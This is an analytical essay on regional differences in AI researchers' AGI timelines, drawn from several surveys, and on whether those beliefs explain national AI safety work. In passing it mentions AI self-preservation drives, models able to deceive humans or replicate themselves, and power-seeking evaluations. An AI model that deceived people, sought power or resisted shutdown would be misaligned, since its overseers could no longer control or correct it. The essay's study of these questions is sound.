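# National differences in AGI expectations among AI researchers and their effect on safety work

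## What is being compared, and how belief could affect safety work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. AI researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build it, and their views vary partly by country. Countries also differ in how much they do to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. The differences in expectations might explain the differences in safety work, since people who think a powerful and possibly dangerous technology is close have the most reason to prepare for it.

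Broadly, safety work seems more common where researchers expect AGI later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that machine-learning researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI decades sooner than those who had studied in North America. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed researchers in 2023, found a smaller gap in the same direction between Asia and everywhere else. The best-known safety organisations are in the United States and Britain, and both governments founded AI safety institutes in 2023. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) noted that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety research compared with their American counterparts.

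### The terms

Surveys rarely use the term AGI. The research group AI Impacts, whose surveys supply the regional figures above, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An earlier survey used a less demanding definition, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and Grace and colleagues remarked in 2017 that easier definitions should produce earlier dates. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) polled 111 AI experts using a third definition, AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which does not require physical skills such as folding laundry.

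The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents as a group gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Other respondents were asked about the automation of all occupations, which is nearly the same event, and gave it a 50% chance only by 2116.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or HLMI will arrive, usually the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of it arriving. That year alone doesn't show how uncertain the person is. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2047, but also a 10% chance by 2027. Someone who takes a 10% chance seriously may act as though AGI is near, even if their median date is two decades away.

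What people expect to happen around that date often depends on their view of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about a version of the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong.

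Safety work is research, testing and oversight meant to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm. It includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and evaluation, which means testing systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Product-focused work aims mainly at something to sell or deploy. The two overlap, because a model that invents facts is a poor product and also a hazard if a hospital uses it. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Jeffrey Ding describes a safety benchmark run by a Chinese state think tank. In April 2024 it covered such things as a model's "appeal for power". An update a year later kept the benchmark's name but reported only how often models made things up, a shift towards product quality.

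A national research culture is the set of expectations, incentives and norms of speech common among researchers in one country. It is an average, and researchers within a country disagree. According to Sheehan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, the laboratory director Wen Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Bowen Zhou, head of the Shanghai AI Lab, called for research to shift urgently towards safety.

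### Four beliefs

Gao's views do not fit on a single scale from sceptic to believer. In a paper co-written in 2021, Gao warned that an AGI able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion" with a catastrophic result by default, and set out technical countermeasures. Gao, an influential scientist, thinks that AGI is possible and dangerous and that safety research would help, but does not think AGI is near.

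People can hold some of these four beliefs without the others. A company founder may think AGI is three years away and harmless. A pessimist may think it is near and deadly but expect nothing from technical research, and so conclude that the sensible course is to stop building it. Someone who holds all four beliefs has the strongest reason to spend on safety now, but a person who thinks the danger is distant could also reasonably start early if they expect the research to take decades.

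Field's results show that these beliefs are only loosely connected. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The questions do not fully separate the beliefs. "Too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a claim about timing with a judgement about priorities. Field's closest question on feasibility was whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, which someone may deny while expecting AGI by another route.

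The newsletter ChinaTalk defines being "AGI-pilled" as believing that AGI is possible, likely within years, and therefore worth heavy investment. This definition does not include any belief about danger, so evidence that a laboratory is AGI-pilled is not evidence that its staff worry about AGI, let alone that they think safety research would help.

### Two Chinese terms

The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence". It can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many things but not necessarily as well as a person. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese AI documents, chose this second meaning for Yuan's interview *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI. Two CSET analysts, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, reject the distinction.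 They told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and that writers use the Chinese term and "AGI" interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They added that the Chinese term came from a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised "AGI" in English, and that it referred to the same concept.

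Neither rule works for every text. Zhu, who heads Peking University's AI institute, told Yuan that general AI must handle unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and decide according to its own values. That is much more than general-purpose software, regardless of the wording in the English edition. By contrast, ChinaTalk cites a 2023 commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that used the term for systems that can do several kinds of task. Always translating the term as "AGI" will therefore produce too many Chinese believers, and always using "general-purpose AI" will have the opposite effect. Checking each document for a claim about matching or passing human ability is safer.

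The word 安全 (*anquan*) makes safety work harder to count, because it means "safety" or "security" depending on context. Sheehan warns that it blurs extreme risks together with the cybersecurity of AI models and with "content security", the control of politically sensitive material. Sheehan and Ding both use "safety/security" where the sense is unclear. Both senses sometimes appear in the same document. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a Chinese technical document with instructions for companies to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans or replicate itself, and to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" prompts three times in a row.

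The national standard that grew out of it, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has been in force since November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, notes that violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, and that one set of sample test questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Some of the other risks match international practice. A Chinese company that spends heavily on passing this test is doing *anquan* work, but much of it would not count as AI safety in London or San Francisco.

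Counts of papers or budgets therefore need to be filtered by the kind of safety work they cover. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks Chinese safety research, distinguishes evaluations of frontier risks, such as power-seeking and help with chemical or biological weapons, from evaluations of toxicity, bias and content security. The English term "AI safety research" can also be too broad. Grace and colleagues gave respondents a definition that included policy research on maximising AI's public benefits, and one version also included work on biased models.

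### How belief and safety work could be linked

If sound measurements showed that countries whose researchers expect AGI sooner do either more or less safety work, several mechanisms could explain the result.

Belief in near AGI may raise safety investment, but only among people who also hold the other three beliefs and think nobody else will do the work for them. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics says that Chinese laboratories are more serious about AGI than most observers think, but see themselves as fast followers who can piggyback on American alignment and security work. A laboratory in that position could expect AGI soon, fear it, and trust safety research to help, yet still spend almost nothing on that research.

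The same belief may instead make people want to build faster. Thompson describes a common American argument that the United States must slow down before it builds something beyond human control, but it cannot do so unless China does, and China will not, so nobody slows down. In this argument, short timelines and real fear lead to faster development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race narrative has crowded out meaningful policy in both countries.

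What people have may also shape what they believe. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, thinks that China's view of the future of AI is shaped by its manufacturing strength and shortage of chips, and the American view by an abundance of chips. Zhu put the point more sharply, telling Yuan that the idea that AGI depends on huge quantities of data and computing power helps to entrench American dominance, and that American technology shares have soared alongside it. Cause and effect can be reversed in individuals too. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave higher odds of disaster, but cautioned that people may think about the subject because they are already worried.

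A third factor, such as money, chips or state demand, could also drive both belief and safety work. In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate on why no Chinese company had built a cluster of 100,000 advanced chips. One side blamed American export controls. The other replied that China had added an estimated million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small sites, and lacked only an investor who believed in AGI enough to bring them together. ChinaTalk thought the sceptic argued better overall, but the cluster would be missing under either explanation. Thompson reports that confidence in Chinese indifference to AGI has since weakened, partly because of a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which the founder of the AI company DeepSeek appears committed to building it.

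### Individuals, companies and countries

Each mechanism predicts something different depending on who is under comparison.

| Mechanism | Individuals | Companies | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief raises safety work | Researchers whose timelines shorten move into safety | Firms that expect AGI soonest give safety the largest share of their budget | Where experts and officials expect AGI soonest, safety takes the largest share of AI spending |
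| Belief raises speed | Researchers whose timelines shorten join the teams building the largest models | Firms cut testing time as AGI looks closer | Governments subsidise chips and resist rules that slow developers |
| Position shapes belief | Views shift after a change of job | Talk of AGI follows new funding and chip purchases | Ideas of AGI match national industrial strengths |
| A third factor drives both | Timelines predict little once one knows the employer and the funding | Among equally rich firms, belief makes no difference | Rich countries with many chips have more talk of AGI and more safety work |

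Timing is the most useful evidence for separating these explanations, since a belief that appears only after the funding cannot have attracted it. The comparison also depends on whether safety work is measured as a total or as a share of all AI work, because a country with a very large AI industry can publish the most safety papers while devoting a tiny fraction of its effort to them.

A correlation among researchers within each country need not hold across countries. Suppose two countries have 100 AI researchers each. In the first, 30 expect AGI soon, and 20% of them work on safety, compared with 10% of the other 70, for a total of 13 safety researchers. In the second, 60 expect AGI soon, but safety jobs are scarce, so only 5% of them work on safety, compared with 2.5% of the other 40, for a total of four. Within each country, researchers who expect AGI soon are twice as likely to work on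 safety, yet the country where more researchers expect it has less than a third as many safety researchers. Someone who looked only at national averages would wrongly conclude that expecting AGI soon discourages safety work.

The regional surveys class people by where they took their first degree, and Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that many of the Asian respondents had since left Asia to study or work. A researcher who graduated in Beijing and now works on alignment in California counts as Asian in the timeline figures but as American in any count of safety jobs.

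## Forecasting surveys: who expects human-level AI sooner

The evidence that researchers educated in Asia expect human-level AI sooner begins with the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two leading machine learning venues, and 352 (21%) replied. Overall, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. That figure was 30 years for those who had taken their first degree in Asia and 74 years for those who had taken it in North America. The difference was slightly larger between the two countries with the most respondents, where the figures were 28 years for China and 76 years for the United States.

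Only some respondents received the HLMI question, which drew 259 answers, so each regional figure probably rests on fewer than a hundred people. The regional labels are based on where respondents took their first degree, which is a poor guide to where they work. In a 2019 survey of authors from the same two conferences, 39% of the respondents whose education could be traced had taken a first degree in Asia, but only 12% of respondents worked there (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Most of the "Asian" respondents must therefore have been working on other continents. The labels are also an unreliable guide to nationality, since by one estimate cited in the paper they put up to 20% of people in the wrong country.

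The 30-year figure therefore comes mostly from researchers working outside Asia. It also combines answers from people who studied in China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and only those who studied in China were a large enough group in 2016 to have a separate published median.

### Forecasts for particular jobs

In 2016 a smaller group answered questions about when machines could do particular jobs better and more cheaply than people. The table shows how many years after 2016 they expected the chance of this to reach 50%, by the region where they earned their first degree.

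| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Retail salesperson | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeon | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researcher | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All occupations | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

The Asian-educated group gave earlier dates than the North American-educated group on every line, but the gap varied widely. It was less than five months for truck drivers, while for retail sales the North American-educated group expected to wait twice as long. The European-educated group gave by far the earliest date for AI researchers, the job that matters most for recursive self-improvement. A European-educated researcher might therefore expect that feedback loop to start sooner than an Asian-educated one would, despite expecting full automation later. These figures are rough, since only 97 people in the whole survey answered the question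 about all occupations.

Grace and colleagues also tested whether other differences among respondents could explain the gap in HLMI forecasts. They regressed the logarithm of each person's predicted wait on region, gender, citations, seniority and question wording. With the other factors held constant, respondents with a first degree from North America predicted a wait about 2.9 times as long as those with a first degree from Asia, and respondents with a first degree from Europe predicted one about 1.7 times as long. Citations and seniority made no clear difference. The method gives little weight to extreme answers, so the gap was not created by a few people who named dates thousands of years away.

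### The later surveys

Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey is the weakest of the four. Of the 2,652 authors they contacted, 524 replied and 289 gave usable forecasts. They asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is an easier standard to meet than HLMI. The group as a whole gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060.

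People with a first degree in Asia again gave earlier dates than those with one in North America. The paper describes their timelines as 49% shorter, but its regression table implies about 38%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2% to 60%, because a coefficient on a logarithmic scale is not a percentage. Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of their significant results would survive a correction for the number of variables they tested, which guards against chance findings. The 2019 result is weak evidence on its own, but it points in the same direction as the others. The samples from single countries were too small to compare countries with confidence: 59 people had studied in the United States, 41 in China, 25 in India and 17 in Germany.

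AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778, and published both sets of results together in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. In both years, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America. Grace and colleagues give the size of the gap only for 2023, when respondents with a first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than respondents from all other regions combined. The 2023 comparison includes far more people than the earlier ones, with 624 from Asia, 499 from Europe and 414 from North America.

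The regional gap in forecasts probably narrowed between 2016 and 2023, but by less than the drop from 44 years to 11 suggests. The 2016 figure compares Asia with North America, the region with the latest forecasts. The 2023 figure compares Asia with a pool that includes Europe, which lay between the two in the 2016 regression. Timelines also shortened overall. In 2016 the gap was about as long as the whole group's expected wait of 45 years, and in 2023 it was a little under half of an expected wait of 24 years.

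### Good and bad outcomes

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Among respondents with a first degree from Asia, the median probability was 15% for an extremely good outcome and 30% for a good one, compared with 10% and 25% among those with a first degree from North America. The Asian group's median for a bad outcome was lower, at 10% compared with 15%. Both groups had a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

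On separate questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 10% among Asian-educated researchers and 5% among both North American- and European-educated researchers. The contrast with the first set of answers may come partly from the wording. Respondents did not have to assume that HLMI would arrive when answering the extinction questions, so those who doubted it would had a reason to give a lower number. These questions also covered disempowerment, not just extinction. Respondents favour round numbers like 5% and 10% on such questions, so a small shift in opinion can double a median.

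Respondents educated in Asia seem to have been somewhat more hopeful about HLMI and no less worried about the worst case. This makes it less likely that their countries do less safety work because researchers expect AGI soon but think it harmless. However, the survey groups respondents by where they were educated, so these answers do not show what people working in Asia think.

### How individual answers become a group forecast

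"Asian respondents expect HLMI in 30 years" means that the group's average estimated probability of HLMI having arrived reaches 50% in 30 years, which may not match a typical respondent's forecast. Each respondent gives three points, for instance the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. Analysts fit a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to those points to estimate that person's probability for every year. They then average the probabilities across respondents for each year.

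For example, suppose each person's curve is exponential, the simplest member of the gamma family. Someone whose 50% date is m years away then gives HLMI a chance of 1 − 2^(−t/m) of arriving within t years. Suppose also that 75% of a group have a 50% date 20 years away, and the other 25%, the deep sceptics, have one 200 years away. After 29 years, the majority's curve has reached about 63% and the sceptics' curve about 10%. The average, weighted by the size of each camp, is 50%, so the group's combined 50% date is about 29 years away.

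If half the group are sceptics and each kind of person's beliefs stay the same, the forecast moves to about 52 years, even though nobody in the group has a 50% date near then. At 52 years, the two curves stand at roughly 84% and 16%.

The same arithmetic can reproduce the 2016 result. A group made up of these two kinds of people has a forecast of 30 years if about 27% are deep sceptics, and 74 years if about 61% are. The gap between Asia and North America could therefore come entirely from a difference in the share of deep sceptics. The published medians also fit a general shift, in which nearly every North American-educated researcher expects to wait longer.

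The 2016 regression used individual answers, but it does not show which of the two explanations is right. A difference between 27% and 61% in the share of sceptics would by itself make the average predicted wait among North Americans about 2.2 times as long, when averaged on a logarithmic scale, which is not far from the 2.9 in the regression. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing the full distribution of individual answers in each region.

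Which of the two explanations is right matters for safety work. If the gap comes from the share of sceptics, North America still has many researchers whose timelines are as short as anyone's in Asia. In the example they are 39% of the group with the 74-year forecast, which would be more than enough to staff a safety field. The region could then have a late average forecast and still do much of the safety work, because the people who do that work need not resemble the average. A general shift would leave far fewer researchers with short timelines, making it harder to reconcile the concentration of safety work in North America with the idea that short timelines motivate it.

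People who think HLMI will never arrive affect the average especially strongly. The gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent "never". In 2023 Grace and colleagues entered such answers as 100 million years, which adds practically nothing to the average in any year of interest. If 30% of a group answered "never", the average probability among the rest would have to reach 71% before the whole group's average reached 50%. With the example's 20-year curves, that would take 36 years.

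Zhang and colleagues preferred to take the median of the numbers that define people's curves instead of averaging the curves. This method is less sensitive to extreme answers. For their 2019 respondents as a whole, the two methods gave almost the same 50% year. The regional gaps could still differ between methods, since the 50% year for a region with many sceptics could change while the overall year barely moved.

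### The effect of wording

In each of the AI Impacts surveys, half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a given number of years. The two questions are logically equivalent. But in 2023, people who named a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, a larger difference than the 11-year regional gap. The published forecasts weight the two versions equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

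Asking about jobs first has an even bigger effect. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, gives simple medians from the 2016 survey, without fitted curves. Among respondents who named a year, those asked directly about HLMI gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance. Those who first considered several specific occupations, and then estimated when machines could do all occupations, gave a median of 90 years. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for all occupations.

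The regional figures contain the same contradiction. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia predicted that machines would surpass people at every task in 30 years but would take 109 years to take over the job of AI researcher, even though that job is made up of such tasks. Different people answered the two questions, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a 79-year gap. None of these numbers can reflect a firm belief that someone has planned a career around.

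Wording cannot easily explain the regional gap, though, because respondents were randomly assigned a version regardless of region. The gap also appears under both definitions. In 2016, North Americans' forecasts were 44 years later than Asians' for HLMI and 64 years later for the automation of all occupations. Random assignment cannot rule out that people trained in different places read the same words differently. A researcher who takes "every task" to mean every task done on a computer will give an earlier date than one who includes physical work such as plumbing. The direction of the gap is therefore much better established than its size in years.

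### Who answered, and the critics

AI Impacts' surveys had response rates of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, even though respondents in 2023 could claim $50 or an equivalent reward. The invitations said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on danger. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents from 2023. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The reward may partly explain the regional difference, because in some countries the payment service allowed only a donation to charity.

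A shortage of replies from Asia would make the worldwide forecast later, but it would not create a gap between regions. Non-response would do that only if researchers who expect HLMI soon were more likely to reply in one region and sceptics were more likely to reply in another. Grace and colleagues cannot rule this out, because nobody knows the timelines of people who did not answer, but there is no particular sign of it. In 2016 the regional make-up of respondents and non-respondents differed by no more than chance would produce, and in 2023 only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

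The choice of conferences is a more serious limit here, because the surveys cover only people who publish at a few selective international venues. They leave out engineers who do not publish, researchers who write mainly for journals in their own language, and nearly all the executives and officials who decide how much to spend on safety. Surveying a narrow technical field seems to matter less. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 results with a separate survey of AI and robotics experts by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, and the forecasts were within eight years of each other.

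Several researchers object to the surveys on broader grounds. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined to take part in 2023 because many questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear human extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risks before giving a number. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, complaining that the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

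Other critics questioned the survey's funding and sample. AI Impacts has received funds from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and regards advanced AI as a leading threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the movement, said some people in the field thought the focus on this threat crowded out other problems. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics and suspected that junior people were more likely to respond.

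Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take extinction from AI seriously. She told Scientific American that she had written one of the best summaries of the arguments against expecting it, and that people at AI Impacts held more varied views than is often assumed. Her team had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six to try to address earlier complaints about small samples.

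The citation figures show that junior people are more likely to answer, as Mitchell says, but this seems to have made little difference in 2023. An extremely bad outcome was given at least a 5% chance by 58% of all respondents and 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. Dietterich's objection is harder to answer for the questions about outcomes and extinction than for the timelines, because people answering the HLMI question were not asked to assume that HLMI would arrive and could answer "never". Alarming questions would also tend to push everyone's answers in the same direction, leaving the difference between regions mostly unchanged.

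### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The 2023 respondents expected mathematics to be among the last skills AI would master. Grace and colleagues report that respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. Less than three years later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

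The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started using the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute bears on whether the agents had human help, but the forecast is wrong even if this case is excluded. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", that one of its models had found, without human input, the core of a disproof of a central conjecture in computer science. The forecast for routinely proving publishable theorems, 43 years in 2016 and 22 years in 2023, now looks far too long as well.

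Researchers have also predicted some milestones too early. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022, but it had reached two, beating top players at poker and professional testers at Atari games. AI had still not won the contest in the video game Angry Birds, the milestone respondents had expected first.

Later survey results loosely favour the forecast of the Asian-educated respondents. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2046, while the North American-educated gave the same chance by 2090. By 2023 the forecast of all respondents together was 2047, close to the Asian-educated forecast of seven years earlier. Part of that shift may reflect a change in who answered, since people with an Asian first degree made up about 31% of respondents in 2016 and 39% of those in the 2023 regional comparison.

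The mathematical results are weaker evidence than they appear. HLMI requires machines to be better at every task, including physical ones, and the 2023 respondents expected it to take 17 years for a machine to learn to wire a house. The published forecasts for mathematics also combine all regions, so they do not show whether Asian-educated researchers expected these results sooner than their colleagues did. That they expected HLMI sooner does not necessarily mean they expected the mathematical results sooner. Among their 2019 respondents, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how early a person expected human-level AI and how early that person expected the individual milestones.

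## Attitude surveys: whether expecting AGI goes with concern about safety

Forecasting surveys show when researchers expect human-level AI, but not whether those who expect it also worry about it. Several surveys cover both expectations and concern. None was designed to compare countries, though a few give results by region.

The largest survey, by a team at University College London (UCL), is reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, and respondents were not paid. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people whose answers it analysed were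 4.3% of those invited. Of those who named a country of work, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or research organisations.

Of the survey's respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. They decided for themselves what AGI meant.

The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes an irreversible catastrophe. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

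O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The answers support this less strongly than the 3.4% figure for existential risk suggests, because that figure would leave out anyone whose second-greatest fear was extinction. The team also counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the five categories make up as much as 12% of answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one. That is still well below the total for malicious use and other misuse, which is about 20%.

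### More worry and more haste

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%). They were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 29% of all respondents supported this and four in ten opposed it.

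These results fit both mechanisms described earlier, since belief in AGI could draw some people into safety research and make others want to build faster. If those who answered the open question were typical of the whole sample, about 1,900 of them thought AGI inevitable, and only about 95 of these named existential risk or alignment. The other 1,800 could account for all the extra enthusiasm for speed. Concern about safety and enthusiasm for speed can also coexist in one person. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

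The survey does not show which attitude came first, either. An enthusiast may call AGI inevitable because that makes building it easier to defend. A researcher who took up alignment for its technical interest may then have picked up that belief from colleagues.

The UCL result cannot show whether people with short timelines worry more than people with long ones, because believing AGI is inevitable is different from expecting it soon. Someone who expects AGI in 2300 can call it inevitable, and someone who expects it by 2030 can disagree because governments might still ban it. In a Chinese survey of students and scholars in AI-related fields, run by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, 76% thought "strong AI" could be achieved, but most did not expect it before 2050.

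### The missing breakdown by country

The UCL survey could reveal a good deal about national differences, but the team has not published the necessary figures. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers based in Britain did not differ markedly from the rest on any major issue, but their paper gives no results for other countries. The first report on the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists no national comparison among its main findings, and the public record for its March 2025 version contains a report but no dataset.

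The percentages imply that about 940 respondents worked in the United States and 300 in China. Random samples of that size would reliably reveal a gap of about seven percentage points between the countries in the share of researchers who think AGI inevitable, but this survey reached only people who publish in English and chose to reply. The responses would still be far better evidence on China than any other researcher survey described here, and the survey groups people by where they work, which is what matters for comparing safety jobs.

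### Tools and agents

Field's survey of 111 experts suggests why belief in AGI can go with either caution or haste. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew four ideas from safety research. The answers formed two loose clusters, and people in either one could think AGI is inevitable. The first group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can simply switch off a misbehaving AI, and they wanted AGI sooner. The second group saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation, and they gave safety research more weight.

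The next table gives average answers by profession, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
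| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were the most likely to think that existing methods can produce AGI, and the least likely to dismiss it as too distant. This is consistent with belief in near AGI drawing people into safety work. But the group had only about ten people, and Field recruited most of them through a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Such a programme attracts people who already hold these views and probably strengthens those views.

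Members of the industry group were the most likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but also the most likely to reject the idea that safety work wastes time. They may have taken "safety work" to mean the everyday work of making products reliable, which a company needs whatever it believes about AGI.

Many respondents knew little about the arguments for concern. Field found that 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, which Field takes as a reason to explain them better. But the more concerned respondents may have learned about these ideas because they were already worried, as may the AI Impacts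 respondents who had thought most about the subject.

An earlier survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), found a much weaker link. It covered the machine-learning researchers whose 2019 forecasts appear in the previous section. Among the 284 who answered the questions on safety, each extra point of familiarity on a scale from 0 to 4 went with only a tenth of a point more support for prioritising safety, on a scale from −2 to 2. This link was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

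The 2016 and 2019 surveys used different definitions of safety research. The 2019 questionnaire defined it as making AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends. Someone who expects no AGI at all could want more of that work. The share of respondents who wanted safety to have a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2019, but part of the rise may come from the change in definition.

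### Doubts about current methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds were academics, and 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% chose reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

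A researcher may think that AGI needs one more breakthrough and still expect it within five years, so the result doesn't show widespread disbelief in AGI. In the same survey, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. That question asked respondents to choose between caution and ambition, and many people who expect AGI soon would choose caution.

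*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) found similar doubts about existing systems. Among 303 researchers in AI, linguistics, neuroscience and related fields, 29% considered current language systems intelligent. All these answers predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which may have changed some researchers' views of what current methods can do.

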